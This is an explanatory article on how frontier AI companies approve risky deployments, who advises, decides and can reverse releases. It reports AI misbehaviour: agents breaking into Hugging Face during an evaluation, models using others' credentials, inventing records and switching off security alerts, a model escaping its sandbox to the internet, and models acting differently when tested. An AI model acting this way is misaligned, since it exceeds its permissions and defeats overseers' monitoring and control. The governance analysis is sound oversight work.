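# Internal accountability for approving risky AI deployments

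## What it means to approve a risky deployment

Internal accountability for risky AI deployments covers who inside an AI company may approve a risky activity, what that person must know first, and who answers for the decision if harm follows. An approval is a decision by someone with authority that the activity may proceed. Accountability matters most at the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models. The abilities that make these models useful to programmers and biologists can also help someone attack a hospital's network or make a pathogen. Governments have begun to regulate these companies, but the companies still mostly decide for themselves whether to proceed.

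Many of the rules for such decisions are in safety frameworks, in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what must be in place before they proceed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. OpenAI (2025) dates the first version of its framework to December 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks include something on accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and only eight for halting development. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish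 and comply with one. The European Union has a code of practice that covers similar matters. OpenAI (2026) responded in May 2026 with a second document for legal purposes, alongside its original framework.

The approver is the person or body whose yes is both necessary and sufficient. The engineers who run the tests, the safety staff who write recommendations and the lawyers who comment on them are advisers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to the extracts in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The distinction matters after an accident, because if the company never settled who was advising and who was deciding, everyone involved can claim to have offered only an opinion.

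### Where a developer has to say yes

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment more broadly than a single launch, to include releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Some of the decisions that matter come before deployment.

Training is the earliest step a company may need to approve. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of practices that officials compiled for that year's AI Safety Summit, includes risk assessment before development as well as before release, because a high-risk model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The model's weights are stored in files that can be stolen or leaked. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also gives a practical reason to start early: risk work is less of a burden if the developer does it before the final training run.

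A training run also needs approval more than once. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new route with no ready precedent, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It needs safeguards during development, whatever the release plans. By September 2026, OpenAI was also arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally that documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a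 structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, but its proposal would still make continuing a run a separate decision, and someone would need the authority to stop the run.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Such a model may operate close to the source code and to the systems that monitor it, a risk that is easy to underrate because no customer is involved. OpenAI's 2025 framework warns that a model able to evade sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. At the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, before large-scale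 internal deployment. Someone then has to judge when internal use has become large-scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can later narrow or withdraw access, but if it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and users may remove the safeguards. The UK government lists these two kinds of release as different stages, along with a step that is easier to miss, giving an existing model new powers such as tools or internet access. Approving a model as a chatbot doesn't include approval to give it a web browser and a company credit card. The government's list also includes trying small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones, which in effect splits one big approval into several smaller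 ones.

Someone has to approve testing as well, because good tests sometimes require running a dangerous model with weaker protections. Evaluators who see only the version that refuses dangerous requests learn little about what a user could do after breaking through the refusals. The same British document therefore recommends giving outside evaluators versions without safety mitigations, and suggests that they work through an interface that stops anyone from copying the model. Tests can also go wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives that incident as one of two developments that led the company to tighten safeguards. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical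 threshold for cybersecurity.

The remaining decision, which resembles editorial policy, is what a product may say: whether a chatbot may flirt, what it tells a user who mentions suicide, how it treats a user who is probably fourteen. These rules mostly fall outside the safety frameworks, which aim to prevent catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a conversation that contributes to one person's death falls far below that threshold. Some of the twelve frameworks that METR compared are partial exceptions (Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and illegally discriminatory outputs), but a reader who looks only at safety frameworks will miss a class of approvals that can do serious harm one user at a time.

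### Accepting the risk that remains

Safeguards rarely remove a risk altogether. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and risk acceptance is the recorded decision that it is low enough, or justified enough, to proceed. Deciding that a risk is low enough means comparing it with a limit, while deciding that it is justified means weighing it against something else, such as the system's benefits or the cost of further precautions. One example the UK government gives is a familiar industrial test, under which a developer should accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The government also advises companies to reassess the risk after adding the safeguards they had agreed in advance, since these may turn out to be too weak.

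OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document from May 2026, shows how one company applies the two terms. Staff consider how large and how likely the harm is, judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and add a safety margin. If the residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk to that level. If the risk is within that level, the company may approve continued development, internal use and deployment. It then documents why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out.

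Approving a risky deployment depends a good deal on the judgement of the people involved. OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Test results inform that judgement but don't settle it. Two competent people could disagree about the same results, so the decision can depend on which of them is the approver.

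### One late release, four ways to ship it

A company that hasn't satisfied its own safety rule by a release deadline has several ways to proceed anyway. Tarn, a hypothetical developer, plans to release a model on Monday. Its safety framework requires testers to first complete sixty safeguard tests, each an attempt to trick the model into helping with a biological weapon. A review group must then study the results and give advice, and the chief executive decides whether to release the model. By Friday evening, the testers have completed forty-one tests.

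Suppose the chief executive signs a paper that permits Monday's release to a thousand customers and gives the testers two weeks to complete the other nineteen tests. This is an exception, which is permission to proceed without having met a rule that applies. The reviewers may have no objection to it. The rule still stands, everyone knows that Tarn has not met it, and the paper records who granted the exception and when it expires.

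Suppose instead that the reviewers study the forty-one results and advise waiting for the rest, but the chief executive tells the team to launch. This is an override, which is an approval against the reviewers' advice. It is also an exception, because the tests are incomplete. If the testers had finished all sixty tests and the reviewers had still advised against launching, a launch would have been an override but not an exception, because Tarn would have followed all its rules. An override is not misconduct in itself, since the reviewers would be the approvers if their advice always had to be followed.

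A bypass means going ahead without the required review. For example, Tarn's head of product, worried about a rival's launch, switches the model on for customers on Sunday night and never sends the results to the review group. The group has given no advice that could be rejected, and no one has given permission. A chief executive who launches the model without convening the group also bypasses the review, because the authority to decide after a review does not include the authority to skip it.

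The least visible way to approve a risky deployment is to change the rule that forbids it. On Saturday, Tarn's leadership rewrites the framework so that testers may complete the sixty tests up to thirty days after release. On Monday, the launch complies in full. The model and the evidence are the same as on Friday, but nobody has to ask for an exception and the register of exceptions stays empty. Outsiders may learn of the change late. OpenAI, for example, commits in its legal framework to publishing material changes, with reasons, within thirty days of making them. If Tarn had the same policy, its customers could be using the model for weeks before the public learned that the rule had changed.

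Companies also amend their rules for good reasons, and an amendment alone doesn't show whether the standard became stricter or looser. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical level, and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, which sounds more like tightening than loosening. The 2025 text required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A developer in that position can comply by specifying the safeguards, or it can change the rule by deleting the requirement. Comparing the old text with the new shows whether the requirement was deleted.

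### Deciding, explaining and paying

When people ask who was responsible for a release, they may be asking who made the decision, who has to explain it, or who bears the penalty if it was wrong. People don't distinguish these roles in ordinary speech, but companies often divide them among different people.

Tarn's chief executive made the decision. Suppose a customer gets past the untested safeguards and people are hurt. The head of policy, who had no say in the decision, replies to the regulator's letter and appears before a parliamentary committee. Two years later a court fines Tarn, and the shareholders cover the fine. The chief executive, who may have left by then, has paid nothing and has not had to explain the decision to anyone outside the company.

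Real arrangements allow much the same split. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership decides. In the 2026 legal framework, the section "Allocation of responsibility for risk management" assigns compliance to companies rather than to the executive who approves a release. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code, and the Irish company's board oversees the risk for European purposes. OpenAI also keeps a written justification for each accepted risk, but that document can go unread for years. It does not make anyone explain the decision to somebody who can demand the reasons and act on a poor answer.

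Similarly, a company can be penalized without the person who approved the activity losing anything. In late 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as some eighty incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those are allegations, and whether a court could also hold an individual executive liable depends on local law.

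There are reasons to separate the power to approve a release from the consequences of getting it wrong. A release draws on the knowledge of hundreds of people, and an executive who faced ruin over every misjudgement might refuse useful products or avoid learning anything alarming. But the separation also means that the person with the most power over the risk may have the least at stake. The UK government included "named individual accountability for key decisions" among the practices it listed in 2023. That would at least require the person who made a decision to explain it, though it would not settle who bears the consequences.

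This raises three questions for any company of this kind. How does a senior person's approval change what staff do afterwards and what they feel answerable for? What arrangements exist for making, recording and reversing these decisions, and for attaching consequences to them? And do exceptions erode standards? Erosion is a lasting fall in the standard that people actually apply, and it can happen without any change to the written rule. Accident researchers have studied it in other industries. At Tarn, it would mean that the company also deploys its next model after forty-one tests, and that this time nobody thinks to ask the chief executive for a signature.

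## Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse the decision

At Tarn, the chief executive could approve Monday's launch alone. Similarly, OpenAI's chief executive may release a model even if the company's own safety group advises against it. Anthropic normally requires both the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree. Each company has directors above these people, but they don't usually have to agree before a release. They can step in afterwards, which helps only if they learn of the decision in time and are willing to overrule the executive who made it.

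### OpenAI's chief executive decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, advises the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company was revising in 2026, every covered model goes through automated tests before release, and the group receives a report of the results. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a dangerous capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work by outside specialists.

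If the model has reached a threshold, the group also considers a report on the planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release. Its recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who accepts any residual risk and decides whether to release the model.

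The group makes the final decision on a few earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether a borderline system falls under the framework. These powers can matter a good deal, since a system outside the framework needs no report or recommendation.

But the group isn't independent of the executive it advises. The leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI says the appointments are meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives. They also let the leadership drop a member who has spent the year objecting to launches. The group is supposed to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which probably favours advising a release to fewer customers over advising a delay.

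The leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation because, in OpenAI's word, the group cannot "filibuster". On a narrow reading, this clause only prevents the advisers from blocking a launch by refusing to meet or by repeatedly asking for more studies. On a broad reading, the chief executive may decide before the group has given any advice. If Tarn had this clause, a chief executive who launched on Monday without convening the reviewers could claim that the rules allowed it and that it was not a bypass. For urgent dangers that may require a decision within hours, OpenAI has a separate fast track on which the group handles a report urgently.

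An override leaves evidence inside the company. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. By comparing that summary with what the company released, an employee could often work out that the leadership had rejected the group's advice.

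The same chain applies to some systems that customers never see. OpenAI's examples of covered deployments include significant agents that only its staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. They also include major changes to an existing model's release, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further. If a model might pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will choose a point during development when the framework starts to apply.

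The chief executive also makes management's final decision on amendments to the framework itself, which go to the Safety Advisory Group for a recommendation and then through the standard decision process. The person the rules are meant to restrain can therefore approve a change to them, unless the board objects.

### The directors above OpenAI's management

The board of directors may reverse a decision, or order a different course, "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. This authority is more explicit than anything in Anthropic's policy, but it has two practical weaknesses. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't promise to alert it whenever the chief executive rejects the advisers' recommendation. A launch also doesn't have to wait until the directors have reviewed it.

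Suppose Tarn's board had exactly these powers. The chief executive overrides the reviewers on Friday evening, and customers start using the model on Monday. A director who hears about the disagreement on Tuesday can ask for the papers, and the board can order Tarn to switch the model off. Tarn can do this because the model runs on its own computers, but switching it off doesn't help anyone harmed on Monday. If Tarn had published the weights instead, the board could do little, because people could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

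The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee risk for European purposes, must consider a wider range of harms. Under OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026, a risk counts as "systemic" if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. This threshold is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

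It isn't clear what the Irish directors could do about a launch they opposed. The legal framework has no step at which they approve a release and gives them no express power to reverse one, though they may have other powers under company law. The legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. Under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive decides, so a European regulator who wanted to know who approved a release would have to ask about an executive in California.

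OpenAI's legal department manages updates to the legal framework, and several senior people may propose them, including the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer. The company presents material updates "for oversight" to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which by 2026 belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the group's nonprofit. Presenting updates for oversight is less than asking for the directors' consent.

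### Anthropic asks two people to agree

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, attaches the main approval to a document called a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that the public can use, along with some internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The process has four steps:

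1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in the method, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with those comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment.
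4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors.

In the last step, Anthropic's directors receive any staff criticism of the risk assessment along with the decision, without having to ask for it. OpenAI's directors don't get this automatically. But the criticism reaches Anthropic's board only after the approval. Anthropic has no clause that lets the board or the trust reverse a release, and it doesn't require a release to wait while they read. The board can still act, since it can ordinarily give orders to the chief executive it employs, but it has no agreed procedure for a disagreement that might have to be settled in a day or two.

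Not every new model comes with a Risk Report, so launches between reports also need approval. The officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must also publish an analysis of that model.

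The officer has an unusually broad job. Besides approving deployments, the officer proposes amendments to the policy, checks major contracts against it, decides how to interpret it and receives reports that someone has broken it. One person doing all this knows the rules well and can apply them consistently, but may have to judge a complaint about a launch that he or she approved. Anthropic deals with part of this problem by letting staff report violations to at least one other executive who doesn't answer to the officer. A complaint about the officer's conduct can go to a member of the board.

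The policy is less clear about what happens when the two approvers disagree. If both must approve a release, the officer's refusal should stop it, but Anthropic doesn't state this. It also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. The officer's veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace them than if only the board could.

Anthropic treats internal deployment differently from public release. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if the model could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the company has 30 days after identifying such a model to publish an analysis, and staff may already be using the model. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic decided to deploy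 the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. This review is useful for future decisions, but it does little about a model that has already caused damage inside the company.

Outsiders have a growing role too. Since April 2026, Anthropic (2026) has allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The review is compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week after it is submitted to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days after that. Their comments could therefore appear more than a month after the two executives approved the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before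 the board and the trust do theirs.

### When rivals' risks become the justification

Anthropic does require the board and the trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report in one case, when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's own systems add relatively little danger, given the danger that other developers' systems already pose. Suppose Tarn's model could help an amateur make a pathogen, but a rival has already released a model that is just as helpful. Tarn might argue that withholding its model would protect nobody. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer couldn't accept that argument on their own.

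Asking for more signatures makes sense here. The argument about rivals is sometimes correct, but every company in a race can use it, and each release makes it easier for the next company to do so. It also appeals most to the people who most want to launch. Directors who don't run the product business can better resist it.

Someone has to decide whether the argument played a "major role", and Anthropic doesn't assign that question to the board or the trust. The officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Two executives could present a release as acceptable in absolute terms, mention rivals only in passing, and make the decision themselves. The directors would still receive the report and could object to that description, but only after the executives had approved the release.

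OpenAI also allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but OpenAI requires no additional approver, so the chief executive decides whether the company has met them.

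The two companies also differ on who may change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Under that process, Tarn's Saturday rewrite would have needed board approval.

| | Who advises | Who approves | Who can reverse it | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board, by an express power | Covers some systems, including significant new agents |
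| OpenAI, for EU purposes | Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts | No separate approver | Irish board oversees, with no express power to reverse | Covers some cases, for risks from models that evade oversight |
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Internal experts and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No express power | Covers models with significantly greater risks, sometimes after use has begun |
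| Anthropic, when rivals' risks play a major role | Internal experts and usually some outsiders | The two executives, the board and the trust | No express power | Same as in the ordinary case |

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

A board's willingness to overrule a chief executive depends partly on who can remove the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public. Anthropic created the trust to give them an incentive to consider the public interest.

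Anthropic described the trust's powers in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and in a later amendment. According to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*, the trust should have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees don't manage the company's daily business.

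The seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has no more say over it than the others. Another founder, Daniela Amodei, is both president of the AI business and chair of its board, so the directors' discussion of a disputed launch is led by a senior manager of the business that wants to launch.

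Neither arrangement gives anyone a vote on a particular model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the founders' share counts in the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought a release reckless, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and hope the new directors acted. That could change how the company behaves over a year, but it is a poor way to stop an imminent release.

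Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. He also thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body, though not one devoted to AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the trustees' power depends on the founders' continued willingness to accept it. The trust could still restrain the founders, though less than a vote would, because a public fight with a body created to represent humanity's interests would embarrass a company that advertises its caution.

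### One signature or two

The best argument for a single approver is that everyone knows who approved the release. An executive who decides alone can't claim to have relied on a colleague's signature. When two people must sign, each may read the evidence less carefully because the other is reading it too. At Google DeepMind, councils approve the response to an alert, so an outsider may find it even harder to identify one person who must explain the decision. A single approver can also act quickly, which is valuable when the decision is to shut something down.

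A chief executive who can pause a release is also responsible for the company's revenue, and these duties can conflict. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. This is a good test because almost any safety process looks strong when waiting costs the company nothing. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic has warned investors that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. An executive who pauses a launch can point to that warning when shareholders complain. Mowshowitz is more critical of the filing. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

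The more independently a second approver thinks, the more of the first approver's mistakes they can catch. Suppose Tarn's chief executive would wrongly approve 10 out of every 100 dangerous releases. A second approver who is equally fallible, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the chief executive's, would catch nine of those 10.

Now suppose that the second approver copies the chief executive's answer 80 per cent of the time and thinks independently the other 20 per cent. The chance that a dangerous release gets through is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 8 per cent, so Tarn's second signature has barely reduced the risk from 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters who can appoint and dismiss Anthropic's officer.

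Adding a truly independent approver also blocks more safe releases. If each approver would wrongly refuse 10 out of 100 safe releases, and their mistakes are unrelated, two of them will together refuse 19. That could keep patients waiting needlessly for a useful medical product, but a few unnecessary delays seem acceptable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. The case for another approver is therefore strongest when a mistake would be both severe and hard to undo, as when a company publishes a model's weights or gives a powerful agent access to its own monitoring systems. It is weaker for a small trial that the company can end in minutes.

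Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry cover models that could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic expects that developers of such models will probably need controls to prevent employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. This recommendation concerns the use of a model rather than approval of its release, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it unilaterally. But a company that wouldn't trust its chief executive with unrestricted use of a model has little reason to give that person sole authority to deploy it.

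A company could have both clear responsibility and a second opinion by making the chief executive responsible for every approval and giving a veto to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Nothing would be released without the chief executive's approval, so the chief executive would clearly have to explain a bad release. The veto holder would have to explain any refusal, and might also have to explain why they hadn't blocked a dangerous release. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to this than OpenAI's, but it would be closer still if the board appointed the officer and heard about every disagreement before the launch.

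### Whether a board has ever reversed a release

OpenAI's two frameworks and Anthropic's policy contain no example of a board reversing a release. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because neither company promises to announce a reversal. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, but that might not cover a launch the directors stopped beforehand. Outsiders would see a product released late or not at all, and would probably assume technical problems.

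The directors may also never have needed to use the power. A chief executive who expects the board to object may drop a plan before anyone votes on it, so the power can work and leave no more of a record than a board that never objects. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how often the advisers recommended against a launch, how often the chief executive went ahead anyway, and whether the directors knew at the time. Neither company's framework requires it to publish this information.

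## What the approver is shown and how remaining risk is accepted

An approver rarely sees the tests themselves. Some staff run them, others write up the results, and the approver reads a summary with a recommendation. At each step someone chooses what to leave out, so even a careful approver can accept a risk that the summary misdescribes.

### From a test to a signature

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous ability, such as a score on questions about fixing a failed laboratory procedure. It decides in advance which score would be worrying. A low score can help rule out the danger, but a model may do better once someone gives it better tools or finds a better way to ask, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, so OpenAI then looks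 for stronger evidence, for example from experts who try to get dangerous help from the model.

Tests of safeguards measure whether people can get a model to give the dangerous help it is capable of giving. Suppose Tarn finishes its sixty attempts to trick the model and all of them fail. If one attempt in twenty would normally succeed, there is still about a 5 per cent chance of sixty failures in a row, so Tarn can be fairly confident only that the success rate is below about 5 per cent. After forty-one failures, it could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 7 per cent. Both figures assume that the testers are as good as real attackers, but a criminal who can spend a month on the attack may be better.

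Testing whether a model will misbehave of its own accord is harder still. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes how staff give the model fixed tasks designed to provoke known failures, watch how it behaves in training and in real work, and set other AI agents to search for ways to make it misbehave. Through these searches, staff found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing records to replace lost ones. In real work, an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages.

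Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. To its surprise, OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which of two models is safer, but less reliable for deciding whether a particular model is safe enough, which is what an approver needs to know.

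In its 2025 framework update, OpenAI planned to publish its reports on capabilities and safeguards with each launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The approver can use the reports to decide whether to launch, but the public first sees them after that decision.

### How OpenAI decides that a risk is acceptable

OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 sorts the abilities behind each main danger into three tiers. In biology, a first-tier model offers little more than a search engine does. A second-tier model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. A third-tier model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole production process through connected equipment without human help. The tiers for loss of control are mostly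 exploratory, and OpenAI has hardly begun to define any for harmful manipulation.

For the second biological tier, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is a sensible precaution, because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's, every new one might look only slightly more helpful, and none might ever seem to reach the tier.

A tier describes what a model can do, but the approver still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI gives no figure for the acceptable level of risk or for the safety margin, so no particular test result obliges the approver to refuse.

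The conditions that would invalidate the written justification can be more definite. Tarn's justification might state that the release is acceptable as long as the model can't browse the web. If an engineer later connects a browser, the old approval no longer covers the product and someone has to decide again. This is one of the better features of OpenAI's rule, because it makes approval depend on facts that people can check, but someone has to watch for such changes.

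OpenAI has a related duty to update its reports on models covered by European law. A serious incident or further training that materially changes a model's abilities could require an update. The company also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though people may keep using the old one.

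### Reviews before a model moves on

In its November 2026 account of research, internal deployment and external deployment, OpenAI describes a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may also review the model, so someone has to decide which models the group sees.

Each stage needs its own review because the safeguards change. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI relies heavily on containment during research and keeps frontier training away from the live internet. Once staff start using a model internally, they can give it wider internet access, along with access to Slack and the company's code. OpenAI then depends more on live monitoring and on the model's good behaviour. A reviewer who approved a training run because the sandbox was strong can't use the same argument to approve internal use outside that sandbox.

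Even the argument that a sandbox will contain a model can be wrong. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, and that its Control Room system can halt such a task within 35 seconds. Requiring a justification for every task catches small experiments that a launch review would miss, though busy researchers may be tempted to copy the last approved justification.

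A safety case is meant to be harder to copy, because it sets out an argument that reviewers can challenge step by step. Tarn might claim that a training run can safely continue because the model can't reach the internet and because a monitor would catch it if it did. Tarn would support the first claim with the results of attempts to break out of the sandbox, and the second with tests of the monitor. A reviewer might notice that both safeguards depend on the same server and could fail together, which would be easy to miss in separate test reports. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as meaning that the risk is not unacceptable, so someone still has to define what is unacceptable.

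Under OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for frontier training runs, several senior managers would review the safety case, each with a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers who lead the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal doesn't cover internal or external deployment.

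OpenAI had already delayed a run for lack of evidence. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that in August the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI accepted significant delays to its research, at least for a time.

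### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In the pilot for Anthropic's Risk Reports, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the pilot with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

These reports rely on several kinds of evidence because no single test can show that a model is harmless. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview covers how people use the model, what staff learned from earlier models, how training was monitored, and how well the model can keep secrets. Secret-keeping matters because a model with a harmful plan is less dangerous if it can't hide that plan.

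Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was 186 pages long and covered three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its estimate of the first risk from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because the models had become too good for its best tests to measure, so it had to rely more on other evidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote most of the code that went into its products, but the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

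The most worrying disclosure was about safeguards that Anthropic had wrongly thought were working. From May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic issued its February Risk Report during that period without noticing the gap, and later had to revise part of its verdict on chemical and biological risk. Whoever approved the report could have read every page and still missed the problem. A simple check of whether the filters were running on those chats would have been more useful than having another person read the report carefully.

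Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model it has no plans to release. It is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Internal models like this are hard to cover with a process built around published reports, because Anthropic's policy can allow staff to start using a model before the company publishes its analysis. OpenAI's review is better timed because it happens before internal deployment, although outsiders don't necessarily see it.

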